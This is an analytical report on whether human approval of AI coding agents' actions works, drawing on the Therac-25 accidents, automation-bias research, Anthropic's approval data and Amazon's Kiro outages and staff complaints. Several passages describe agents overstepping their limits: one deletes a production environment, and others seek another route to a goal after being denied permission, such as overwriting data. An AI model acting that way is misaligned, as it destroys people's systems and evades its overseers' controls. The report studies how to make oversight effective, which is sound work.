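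The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code that the clinic's manuals didn't explain. The screen also showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. She couldn't see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause. The machine fired again while he was getting up to find help, and he died five months later.

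Such pauses were routine. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 malfunctions on some days. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to the error messages, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. In Hamilton, Ontario, an operator pressed "P" four times because the display kept showing that the patient had received no dose. An AECL technician later estimated the actual dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

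Dickerson's account mostly matches the investigation, including on the six overdoses and three deaths. He exaggerates in saying that operators restarted the machine "dozens or hundreds of times a day", since the investigation supports only dozens. He also writes that the operator's confirmation was supposed to guarantee safety, but AECL relied mainly on software, which replaced many of the hardware interlocks (physical devices that block a dangerous action) found on earlier machines.

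The investigation also gives less support to his lesson about attention than the op-ed suggests. The radiation had overwhelmed the sensors, so they reported far too low a dose. An operator who read every message carefully would have had the same false information. The first overdose at Tyler came before the machine prompted anyone to press "P". Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient and saw the same code. This time the intercom worked, and she heard him moaning and ran into the room, but he died three weeks after the accident.

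Leveson and Turner call the operator interface "a side issue". They give more weight to AECL's overconfidence in its software and its failure to follow up reports of injuries. The older Therac-20 had the same software error, but its hardware stopped the beam, so the error only blew fuses. An access role offers similar protection.

A better approval step would still have reduced the harm. In November 1985, after the Hamilton accident, Canadian regulators told AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose fault, so that operators could not resume treatment by pressing "P". AECL instead cut the number of permitted restarts from five to three. Four more overdoses followed, and in at least two the operator pressed "P". In the last one, at Yakima, Washington, doing so roughly doubled the dose.

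### Research on attention, trust and skill

Dickerson's argument closely resembles one in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. Bainbridge cites experiments on vigilance, which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer watch effectively for something that rarely happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

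Skills also fade without practice. An operator who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual but may have less after months of only watching. Even a fully attentive operator would face another problem. A company often automates a decision because a computer can make it better than a person, then asks a person to judge whether the computer decided correctly, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

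The half-hour limit doesn't transfer directly to coding agents, because the classic vigilance experiments used brief signals that people missed if they looked away, whereas an authorisation prompt waits for an answer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for medical scans, which stay on the screen until the reader moves on. Breast screening is a closer parallel to approving an agent's commands, because only three or four women in every 1,000 screened have cancer.

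People tend to miss rare targets even when they can take as long as they like. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, causes further mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These results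 show that expertise offers only partial protection, but they don't predict how often radiologists go wrong at work, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of tools in clinical use and no patient's care depended on the answers.

A missing warning can mislead people too. In another study Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

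People sometimes notice when a machine is wrong. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an aid's recommended manoeuvre 75% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. People can also trust each other too much. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A second engineer may therefore defer to a colleague's confident explanation of an agent's plan.

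The evidence on skill loss is thinner. Sánchez found only one study that directly tested it, covering 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the following three months, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study had no comparison group, so a change in patients could explain some of the fall. It also involved doctors who kept doing the procedure, rather than people who only approved a machine's decisions.

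### How often people approve an agent's requests

Coding agents now provide more direct evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

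The same article describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic paid for 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall in the rate during the session supports Dickerson's point about attention. But the rate was already so low early on that fatigue can explain only part of the problem. Many testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking through prompts, or may not have recognised the danger.

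Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own systems. Still, they would have to be several times more careful at work to catch even half of such commands.

Developers who review code carefully don't always check an agent's actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't know of any, perhaps because people who use agents heavily both hear of more incidents and have more approval prompts to answer.

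*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do. For example, a prompt may name a script without showing that it deletes files. Since the study collected only cases that went wrong, it can't show how often prompts prevent damage.

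More training in vigilance wouldn't help an engineer who has switched off the prompts, because that engineer isn't reviewing anything. It also wouldn't help an engineer who sees an uninformative prompt. That situation is closer to the one the Therac-25 operators faced, since they couldn't have learned the true dose by studying the screen.

### Illustration: 1,000 approvals, two of them harmful

Suppose an agent asks an engineer to approve 1,000 actions, two of which would do serious harm. If the engineer catches 70% of harmful actions, as Wolfe's participants did with the rarest targets, an average of 0.6 will get through. If each catch is independent, the engineer has a 49% chance of stopping both (0.7 × 0.7). At a 14% detection rate, close to that of Anthropic's testers, an average of 1.7 will get through and the chance of stopping both is 2%.

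The company would struggle to distinguish these two engineers by their records. The weaker engineer, who approves everything unread, makes the right decision 99.8% of the time. The better engineer would be right at most 99.94% of the time, even if they never wrongly rejected anything. The weaker engineer may also make hundreds of harmless approvals between harmful ones, and so have little reason to change.

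Spending ten seconds on each request takes about two hours and 47 minutes in all. If the company restricts the agent's access so that 980 of the actions can safely run without approval, the engineer could spend more than eight minutes on each of the remaining 20 in the same time. One in ten of those would be harmful, instead of one in 500. This works only if both harmful actions are among the 20, so the company has to sort the actions correctly.

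### Does the argument fit Amazon?

No public account of Amazon's outages clearly describes an approver who stopped paying attention. In the Kiro outage, as reported, and in the retail outage of 5 March, an approval was missing rather than given carelessly. The Kiro outage would fit Dickerson's argument better if the engineer had clicked through authorisation prompts without reading them, but Amazon hasn't said whether any prompts appeared.

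The wiki incident is closer to the research on automation bias, but the engineer who followed the bad advice was doing the work, not just approving it. The radiologists in Sánchez's review also had a full task and still followed bad suggestions. Giving people more to do than click a button may keep them alert and skilled without making them sceptical enough.

Dickerson's argument is more useful as a warning about Amazon's remedies. The company responded by requiring more approvals, and if nearly every request is harmless, reviewers may start to approve requests by habit. An engineer who knows that two colleagues will check a change, as in the 90-day reset, may also take less care over it.

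### Approvers with other work to do

Dickerson criticizes people whose only function is approval, but most engineers who review a colleague's request also write code and repair the service themselves. This work helps them keep the knowledge they need to judge the request. For a similar reason, Bainbridge suggested that factory operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. Engineers may need such practice if agents take over most of their ordinary work. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

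An approver can also investigate before deciding. A reviewer asked to approve the deletion of the Cost Explorer environment could ask what fault it would fix, check whether customers were using the system and propose a smaller repair. Anthropic's figures suggest that people engage more with this kind of decision. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but a plan shows the purpose of an action, which a single command often doesn't.

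Investigation takes time, so it suits a small number of consequential actions. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure even when its automated check is running. Eric Brandwine of Amazon later made a similar argument against asking people to approve every step.

Choosing which actions need approval is itself difficult. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Yan compared approval of each action, automated review by a model, and rules that the participants wrote in advance. The participants' rules blocked the least overreach, meaning actions beyond what the agent should have done. People also explicitly approved most of the overreach at the time. Moving the decision earlier therefore doesn't guarantee a better one, and a company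 may need its most knowledgeable engineers to write the rules.

Armed forces already control weapons in ways other than approving each action. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes how commanders can choose among four levels of autonomy for Aegis, a naval weapons system, according to the threat and the ship's location. Commanders use their judgement when they choose the level, much as an engineer does when limiting an agent's role.

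Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees with Dickerson that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, but is more willing to leave some actions entirely to machines. Pilots of the F/A-18, a US Navy jet, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely, though they remain responsible and watch the launch closely. This practice depends on a flight computer that engineers have tested for a narrow, repeated task. A coding agent that may propose almost any command does not warrant the same trust, so Amazon can learn more from Aegis.

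### Is illusory oversight worse than none?

Dickerson's boldest claim is that in military settings the illusion of human oversight is worse than no oversight, because it "creates confidence without control". Taken alone, an approver who stops only 14% of harmful actions is still better than none. The claim can be true only if having an approver makes people less careful elsewhere. For example, a manager might grant an agent a broader role or decide that a live database doesn't need protection against deletion.

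In the illustration, suppose the company already had an automated check that stopped 89% of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic reports for its own. On average, 0.2 of the two harmful actions would get through. If the company dropped the check because an engineer with a 14% detection rate now had to approve every action, an average of 1.7 would get through. Using both would be safer than using either alone, provided the engineer didn't review less carefully because of the automated check.

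False confidence did this kind of damage with the Therac-25, though the confidence was in the machine more than in its operator. AECL left out hardware interlocks because it trusted its software. After the first overdose at Yakima, hospital staff did not believe the machine could be at fault, partly because AECL had told them recent changes had made it at least 100,000 times safer.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured a similar effect. Participants prescribed medicines with and without software that warns of errors. When the software failed to warn them, they missed 28.7% more errors than they did without it. But correct software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect software increased them by 86.6%. If the cases were otherwise alike, the software would have to be wrong about 40% of the time before it did more harm than good.

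That experiment was about people who rely on software, whereas Dickerson's claim is about organisations that rely on a human approver. To test it, researchers would need to check whether companies give agents wider permissions or remove other protections once a person has to sign off. Without such evidence, the warning is plausible but not established.

A company can at least test whether its own oversight is illusory. Airport security systems sometimes add a false image of a weapon to a scanned bag and record whether the screener notices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method with 102 students who searched for a letter that appeared in only 10% of displays. Their detection in these ordinary trials improved when the researchers added trials that always or often contained the letter and told the students afterwards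 whether it had been there.

Engineers could occasionally receive test requests in the same way, such as a fake command to delete a live environment, which would do nothing if they approved it. Becker and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the test targets resembling the real ones. Practice with deletion commands might therefore do little to help an engineer notice a request for an access role that is far too broad.

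## Amazon staff on the pace of the AI rollout

How carefully engineers review code depends partly on how much time their employer gives them and what it rewards. From November 2025, Amazon employees complained in petitions, internal forums and anonymous interviews about the company's push to use AI, though only some of their complaints concerned safety or review. Some employees objected to using AI at all, while others wanted a different tool. Others complained about time spent correcting bad output, about monitoring, or about the threat to their jobs.

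### The Kiro memo and the demand for Claude Code

In November 2025, a few weeks before the Cost Explorer outage, senior vice presidents Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell told staff that Kiro was Amazon's "recommended AI-native development tool". Amazon would support the outside tools that staff already used but did not plan to add more, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). In October, Amazon had marked OpenAI's Codex "Do Not Use" after assessing it for about six months. It had also briefly given Claude Code that label, but removed it after a reporter asked about it.

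DeSantis and Treadwell wanted staff feedback to improve Kiro, which Amazon had made available worldwide only the week before. Amazon's engineers were therefore testing a new product while using it for their own work.

Many Amazon employees wanted Claude Code instead of Kiro. About 1,500 endorsed formally adopting Claude Code in an internal thread, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*, which summarises a February 2026 Business Insider report. Some found it awkward to sell Claude Code to customers through Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models, when they could not use it freely themselves. Teams needed formal approval to use outside tools on production code, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*.

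These employees wanted Amazon to relax a control on their use of AI, so their thread is not evidence that staff thought the rollout was too fast. Kiro runs on Anthropic's Claude models, so much of the difference between the products lies in the harness, including its rules on authorisation prompts. Those rules matter for safety, but the engineers reportedly objected that the policy was too restrictive and ignored how widely people already used these tools.

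In May 2026, Amazon reversed course and let staff use Claude Code and Codex, as Tangermann describes in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*. By then, Amazon said, 83% of its engineers were using Kiro, up from roughly 70% in the February report. Neither figure shows that engineers preferred Kiro, since Amazon had recommended it and restricted its rivals. Allowing more tools also didn't fix roles with overly broad permissions, which any of the three agents can inherit.

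### The open letter

In late November 2025, the group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published its *AI Open Letter* to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, with over 1,000 employee signatures. The signatories accused Amazon of abandoning its climate goals to build AI and of helping to create a "more militarized surveillance state". They also wrote that Amazon was forcing them to use AI while investing in a future in which it could discard them more easily.

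Amazon staff described "higher expected output and shorter timelines", and orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes. Landymore's *Amazon Programmers Say What Happened After Turn to AI Was Dark* relays earlier New York Times reporting in which Amazon engineers made much the same complaint about deadlines.

*More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the signatories wanted renewable power for all data centres, a say in how the organisation uses AI, and a promise that Amazon's AI would not serve violence, surveillance or mass deportation. These demands were not about deadlines or code review, though shorter deadlines could affect review by leaving engineers less time to read a colleague's change. Amazon called the claim that it had abandoned its climate commitments "categorically false". The letter came out before the December outage, so it cannot have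 been a response to it.

### The 80% target and the leaderboard

Employees told the Financial Times for the February report that Amazon had an internal target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding once a week, and that it tracked progress closely. Engadget describes the target as part of the push for Kiro, while Sherwood News describes it as covering AI generally. According to a summary on the blog Headless Mode, some employees also doubted that the tools were useful for their core work, given the risk of errors. Both that doubt and the senior employee's remark that the outages were "entirely foreseeable" concern safety.

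The target of using AI once a week is easy to meet, since an engineer only has to ask an assistant to explain one error message. Amazon put more pressure on staff by ranking them on internal leaderboards by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token.

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that some employees were inflating their AI usage totals. According to Tom's Hardware, they used MeshClaw, an in-house platform for agents that can start code deployments, sort email and use Slack. Amazon said usage figures would not count in performance evaluations, but several employees believed managers were watching the figures. One said the tracking created "perverse incentives".

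Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, relates this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that people will naturally use a resource more if they think it will help them succeed, but that most won't try a new way of working without some incentive. A target may therefore be useful early on, when many engineers have never tried the tools. It is much less useful to managers who want to know whether heavy users are getting more done.

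Amazon closed a leaderboard called Kirorank in May. The company said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but employees told the technology news site 404 Media that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and waste. Some admitted to cheating, including one who cheated after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

There is no public evidence that this padding caused a fault in Amazon's systems. It still wastes computing time, and pointless tasks are a poor use of a platform that can deploy code, because someone may have to supervise the agents.

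### Amazon's October memo on measuring AI use

Amazon later acknowledged some of these problems. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to engineers published on 27 October, Terkowitz (2026) called measures such as token usage, tool adoption and the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed". The 80% target had been based on one of these measures. Terkowitz, a vice president and distinguished engineer in Amazon's retail business, warned that such measures could raise costs and complexity if managers used them as targets.

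Terkowitz also told engineers that if AI did not help with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and that they should document the reason and raise it with their manager. This gives engineers some protection if they say that a tool makes too many mistakes.

But Amazon kept the measures. Terkowitz wrote that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter", partly because the teams that had embraced AI the most were delivering more. The correlation could have other causes. Stronger teams may adopt new tools sooner, and teams starting new projects may find AI easier to use. The correlation could also weaken if engineers pad their usage.

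In *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, Osmonbekov (2026) recommends that managers find out why the lowest AI users on their teams use it so little, and check whether the highest users' output has risen accordingly. A manager who checks only output could miss a rise in faults or in the time colleagues spend on review.

In *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, technology governance consultant Neely (2026) points out a tension in this advice: "Negative findings are welcomed, and opt-outs are counted." Neely argues that engineers who think adoption figures affect their careers may discuss a tool's failures only in private. Senior managers would then hear mostly about the successes.

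### Time spent correcting AI output

People Matters' *Amazon employees spend more time fixing AI-generated work* summarises interviews with more than half a dozen Amazon employees that the Guardian published in March 2026. A software developer in New York said that Kiro often generated inaccurate code and the job had shifted from writing code to fixing Kiro's mistakes. A supply chain engineer estimated that the AI tools worked properly about one time in three, and said that checking and correcting their output often took longer than doing the task by hand.

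With a success rate that low, the benefit depends heavily on how long checking takes. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, an AI tool does it almost instantly, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to check the result. If two in three results are unusable and the engineer redoes those tasks by hand, the average time is 55 minutes (15 + ⅔ × 60), which saves five minutes. If checking takes 20 minutes, the tool saves no time. An engineer who skips the check appears to save the whole hour every time, although most of the results are unusable.

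A software engineer in Amazon's retail division told the Guardian about a colleague who had reported that an AI agent saved nearly a week on a new feature. Other engineers who reviewed the code left dozens of comments about errors and inconsistencies. After the corrections, the feature had taken at least as long as it would have without AI.

Peer review worked in this case, although the engineer was complaining about wasted time. The reviewers found many faults in the code and had them corrected before release. But a claimed saving for one person became extra work for several others, which usage figures don't measure.

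Osmonbekov reports that Toby Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, has complained about the same problem, even though he had made AI use "a baseline expectation". In September he objected to "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review.

In June, 404 Media's *Sloppenheimer* described a Slack channel where Amazon employees shared memes mocking the company's AI tools and called their output "slop". The memes show that frustration with the tools was familiar enough to joke about, but they are poor evidence of how often the tools fail, since people also joke about tools they find useful.

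### How adoption targets could weaken review

The most direct claim about review comes from an anonymous Amazon engineer interviewed for *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, Fortune, 18 March 2026), who said people had become so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". The engineer also said that even technically skilled staff were moving into more of a "review role" while AI did much of the implementation. If both remarks are accurate, some engineers had stopped reviewing code even though review had become a large part of their job.

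It is unclear whether the engineer meant that developers submit AI-written code without reading it or that colleagues approve it unread. Because Amazon's normal pipeline requires an approval, reviews could look complete in its records even if nobody had read the code.

An adoption target could encourage this by rewarding engineers for using AI but not for reading the result carefully. Counting reviews, one of the measures Terkowitz criticised, doesn't solve the problem, because approving code unread counts as much as reviewing it thoroughly. The target could also give each reviewer more to read, if heavier AI use produces more code.

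Employees may also hesitate to criticise AI output if they think managers want good news about it. The supply chain engineer told the Guardian that Amazon had begun asking in promotion documents how employees used AI. The engineer suspected that the company wanted to keep people who supported its investment. A reviewer who shared that suspicion might be reluctant to tell a colleague to throw away an agent's work and start again.

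David Loker, a vice president at CodeRabbit, told Nolan that it is very easy to measure an increase in output but hard to measure its later effects, such as bugs and cleanup time. CodeRabbit sells code review software, so Loker has a commercial interest in making this point, but it is consistent with the example from Amazon's retail division.

The extra work may also fall mainly on the most valuable reviewers. Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers. Senior developers may get worse output because they attempt harder tasks, or they may notice more of the faults. If they notice more, junior developers would be saving more time partly because they leave mistakes for others to find.

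The claim that Amazon's engineers stopped reviewing code rests on one person's testimony, and Nolan gives no figures for how many changes or teams it describes. The retail engineer's story is evidence against it, since the reviewers in that story left dozens of comments. Amazon could test the claim by checking whether approvals have become faster or comments rarer as AI use has grown, after adjusting for the size of each change.

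The study by He and colleagues makes the claim more plausible, since human review became less common at a company that ordered engineers to double their output with AI. But Amazon's 80% target was for AI use rather than output, and engineers can meet it without writing more code.

Nobody has reported that the target contributed to the December outage. The engineer may have chosen Kiro because of the November memo, or just as easily because they preferred it. The target also doesn't explain why the engineer's role allowed too much access.

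### Monitoring and fear of job loss

Managers at Amazon can use dashboards to see how often team members use certain AI tools, according to the Guardian's interviews. Most of the surveillance described in the open letter is of a different kind. Its signatories objected to police access to footage from Amazon's Ring doorbells and to the company's work for immigration authorities, and they also mentioned the monitoring of warehouse workers. Only the dashboards have a plausible connection with code review, because they help managers press staff to use AI.

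Many of the complaints reflect a fear of job loss. Some months before Amazon began its large job cuts in October 2025, Jassy told staff that he expected AI to reduce the corporate workforce. The company said AI had not directly driven the cuts. Fortune (2025) also cautioned against attributing them entirely or even mostly to AI replacing workers, and noted that Amazon was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other AI infrastructure.

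Amazon has continued to cut jobs on a smaller scale, confirming fewer than 1,000 more cuts in early December 2026 (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*). Corey Quinn objected that layoffs leave fewer people to review changes. Job insecurity could also lead the remaining reviewers to approve doubtful work to avoid seeming slow or hostile to AI, though none of the interviews provides an example of this.

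### How many employees share these complaints?

In response to the Guardian's interviews, Amazon spokesperson Montana MacLachlan said the company has hundreds of thousands of corporate employees who use AI in different ways, and that "the vast majority of teams" report significant value from the tools they use every day. Amazon also said it has seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, which addresses the safety complaint more directly, but it gave no figures.

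The complaints come from a very small share of the workforce. Paoli puts Amazon's total at about 1.53 million people, so 1,000 signatures represent about one employee in 1,500. The signatories were unnamed and ranged from Whole Foods cashiers to IT support technicians, so many may never have reviewed code. The 1,500 supporters of Claude Code equal about 0.4% of Amazon's roughly 350,000 corporate employees, but they would be a larger share of its software engineers, who are the relevant group.

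These percentages don't show that everyone else was content. Many employees may never have seen the letter or the thread, and others may have agreed but feared the consequences of signing. Three Amazon engineers testified publicly in June 2026 in favour of a pause on new data centres in Seattle. *More Than 1,000 Amazon Workers Are Campaigning* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon then opened internal investigations into them, and that they filed a civil rights complaint alleging retaliation. Although unrelated to coding tools, the dispute could make other staff more reluctant to criticise Amazon under their own names.

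Anonymous interviews are likely to overrepresent unhappy employees, who have more reason to talk to journalists and whom journalists have more reason to quote. Several outlets reported similar complaints about pressure and poor output, so it's unlikely that one disgruntled team invented them, though the same people may have spoken to more than one outlet. The interviews are good evidence that these problems exist at Amazon, but not of how common the problems are.

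Amazon's claim about the "vast majority of teams" has a similar problem, because employees who believe managers track their AI use may exaggerate its benefits when the company asks. Teams can also get significant value from a tool while reviewing its output less carefully, so the claim could be true even if the engineer who spoke to Fortune is right.

An independent, confidential survey of a few hundred randomly chosen engineers would be more informative than the petitions or the spokesperson's statement. If 400 answered, the measured share holding a given view would usually be within about five percentage points of the true share, unless those who declined held very different views. The survey could ask how often engineers approve AI-written changes without reading them, though some would probably not admit it.

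## Amazon's later case against approving every step

In April 2026, an Amazon director said that a person had to approve every change an AI system made. Two months later, one of the company's most senior security engineers argued that people who approve one action after another soon do it badly. The two men disagreed about how much a company should rely on approval, but they work in different parts of Amazon, so this was not a formal change of policy. Amazon's tools and documents from that year fall somewhere between the two positions.

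### A person for every change

Steve Tarcza leads StoreGen, a team that helps developers in Amazon's retail business work faster. *Amazon's Internal Probe* (Wondrasek, 2026) reports that he said at the AWS Summit in London that "every mutating step that an AI might do requires a human to approve it". Tim Anderson interviewed him for The Register, a technology news site, which ran the piece under the headline "AWS keynote hypes AI as magic. Its own engineers tell a different story", as reproduced in PulseAugur's *AWS engineers stress human review for AI code, cautioning against 'magic'*.

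A mutating step is one that changes something, such as editing a setting. Reading a log doesn't count. Tarcza extended the rule to publishing a document for colleagues to read. He didn't say whether the approver had to be a second person. He also described the rule as "someone looking at it and validating it", which could mean the engineer who gave the agent its task.

Wondrasek presents the rule as the fix for the Kiro outage. But Tarcza was speaking for a retail team, and the outage happened in AWS, which had announced peer review for production access. Nothing in the interview, as Wondrasek reports it, shows that AWS adopted StoreGen's rule.

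Another StoreGen practice would have done more to prevent a similar outage. Tarcza said his team deployed code with deterministic systems, which do the same thing every time they receive the same input, rather than with AI. An agent without access to the deployment system can't send it a bad command that an engineer might approve without reading.

He was also asked whether Kiro's main selling point, writing a specification first, solves hallucination and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads). He said no, "It reduces it at best." Agents still sometimes went beyond the specification, so someone had to check their work. Tarcza added that Amazon must keep hiring junior engineers, or it would run out of people able to maintain its systems. Amazon seems to be doing so. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* puts the number of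 interns and junior employees at 11,000. They will need time to learn the systems before they can be very useful as reviewers.

### Brandwine's objection

In June, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, took a very different view, telling The Register that people asked to approve an agent's actions start well, then do "an okay job, and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web covered the interview in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*.

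Brandwine blames "normalization of deviance", a subject he has spoken about since at least 2017. The term describes how a shortcut becomes the normal way of working after people take it and nothing goes wrong. In his example, a new nurse in a hospital emergency room responds to every alarm, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones, and eventually someone misses a real emergency.

Brandwine's example differs a little from the lapses of attention in vigilance research, where a tired screener fails to see a target. The nurse hears the alarm but has learned to ignore it. More rest would help the screener but probably not the nurse, who needs fewer false alarms.

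Brandwine may overestimate how well people review at first. Anthropic's paid testers rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If that is typical, a company can't make its approval prompts effective by rotating reviewers more often.

This criticism applies to Tarcza's rule mostly because the rule is so broad. An engineer who must approve every document an agent publishes will approve a great many harmless ones, and so get into the habit of approving without checking. A rule covering only deletions and changes to live systems would produce far fewer requests, and Brandwine's example gives much less reason to expect people to approve those without checking.

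### Accountability end to end

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end", in which a named person remains responsible for an agent's work even if nobody approved each step. Whoever deployed an agent answers for any outage its scripts cause.

To make this possible, Amazon gives each agent its own identity, according to The Next Web. The activity log then records that an agent did something "on behalf of Eric" instead of recording that Eric did it. Brandwine said the aim was to make people think about how they deploy AI without making them afraid to use it.

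A separate identity for Kiro might have prevented the Cost Explorer outage by allowing separate permissions, though better logging alone would not have. According to the Financial Times's sources, Kiro had the same access as the engineer in December. AWS can't easily apply a stricter role to an agent than to the engineer unless the agent has its own credentials. If the newspaper's sources and Brandwine are both right, Amazon either changed its practice after December or doesn't count an agent running on an engineer's laptop as having its own identity.

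Amazon limits an agent's permissions in three layers. Fixed guardrails forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and a temporary policy narrows those privileges to suit the task and the user's intent. The agent can take an action only if its maximum privileges and the temporary policy both allow it and no guardrail forbids it.

An agent's maximum permissions might cover reading logs, changing settings and replacing servers. If an engineer asks it to find out why a page loads slowly, the temporary policy allows it to read logs and change that page's settings. It can't replace a server during this task, although it could during another. An engineer's own role isn't adjusted for each task.

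The temporary policy works only if the system interprets the task correctly. If Corey Quinn's account of the December outage is right, the engineer was in production by mistake and thought the rebuild was routine. A policy based on that intention would have allowed the rebuild, and the fixed guardrail would have had to stop it. In Yan's experiment, the rules participants set in advance blocked the least overreach, which is another reason not to expect too much of the temporary policy.

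### An agent that looks for another way

Brandwine also described "goal-seeking behavior", in which an agent asked to upgrade a database may settle on deleting it and keep trying, even with no attacker involved. In The Next Web's version, the agent deletes the database and recreates it, which closely resembles the reports about Kiro. The resemblance may partly come from the retelling, and the article doesn't mention Kiro or the Cost Explorer outage, so it would be wrong to cite the example as Amazon's admission of what happened in December.

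Other parts of Amazon were also concerned about agents straying from their tasks. Earlier in June, *We may be flying blind* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported on AWS's attempts to deal with the problem, citing Anoop Deoras, AWS's director of applied science for agentic AI.

According to Brandwine, telling the agent that it lacks permission doesn't help, because it looks for another route to the same goal. A role that forbids deleting a database may still let the agent destroy the customer's data by overwriting it with an empty copy or shortening how long the system keeps records. An engineer who sets the agent's role therefore has to consider possible outcomes as well as the names of commands.

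Amazon had more success giving the agent a reason. The system explains that the action would affect production, and the prompt includes the instruction "don't cause a production impact". Brandwine said this had produced "dramatically better results", though The Next Web's report contains no figures.

Explaining a refusal might work because it rules out every command with the same effect. A bare refusal indicates only that one command failed, and a model trained to complete tasks will propose another. But the explanation is only text in a prompt, which the model may not follow, and it depends on the system identifying the environment as live. In December, the engineer may not have known that it was. The explanation is best used with a role that would block the deletion anyway.

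### An agent that investigates alarms

The team that runs the servers behind Kiro published a detailed example of a restricted agent on 21 August. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent whose job is triage, which means working out whether an alarm is real, what has broken and which customers are affected.

One alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's responses began stalling halfway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and another program started a Kiro session to investigate it. The agent measured the problem, tested the competing explanations and, after 13 minutes and 35 seconds, posted a diagnosis that narrowed the cause to a production bug or the way capacity was scaling. The engineer on call read the evidence and replied with one sentence saying what to do next.

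The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team lets it make them freely because they are safe and reversible. The team can put controls on the rest, which don't necessarily change live systems. Some update tickets or the agent's own documentation.

This is close to Tarcza's distinction between steps that change something and steps that don't, but here it greatly reduces the number of calls people must approve. Out of 1,000 calls, only 31 would be anything other than a read. If an engineer had to approve every call, those 31 would be scattered among 969 harmless ones. The proportion depends on the kind of work, though. An agent whose job was to repair systems would make many more changes, so its operator would have far more to approve even if reads were exempt.

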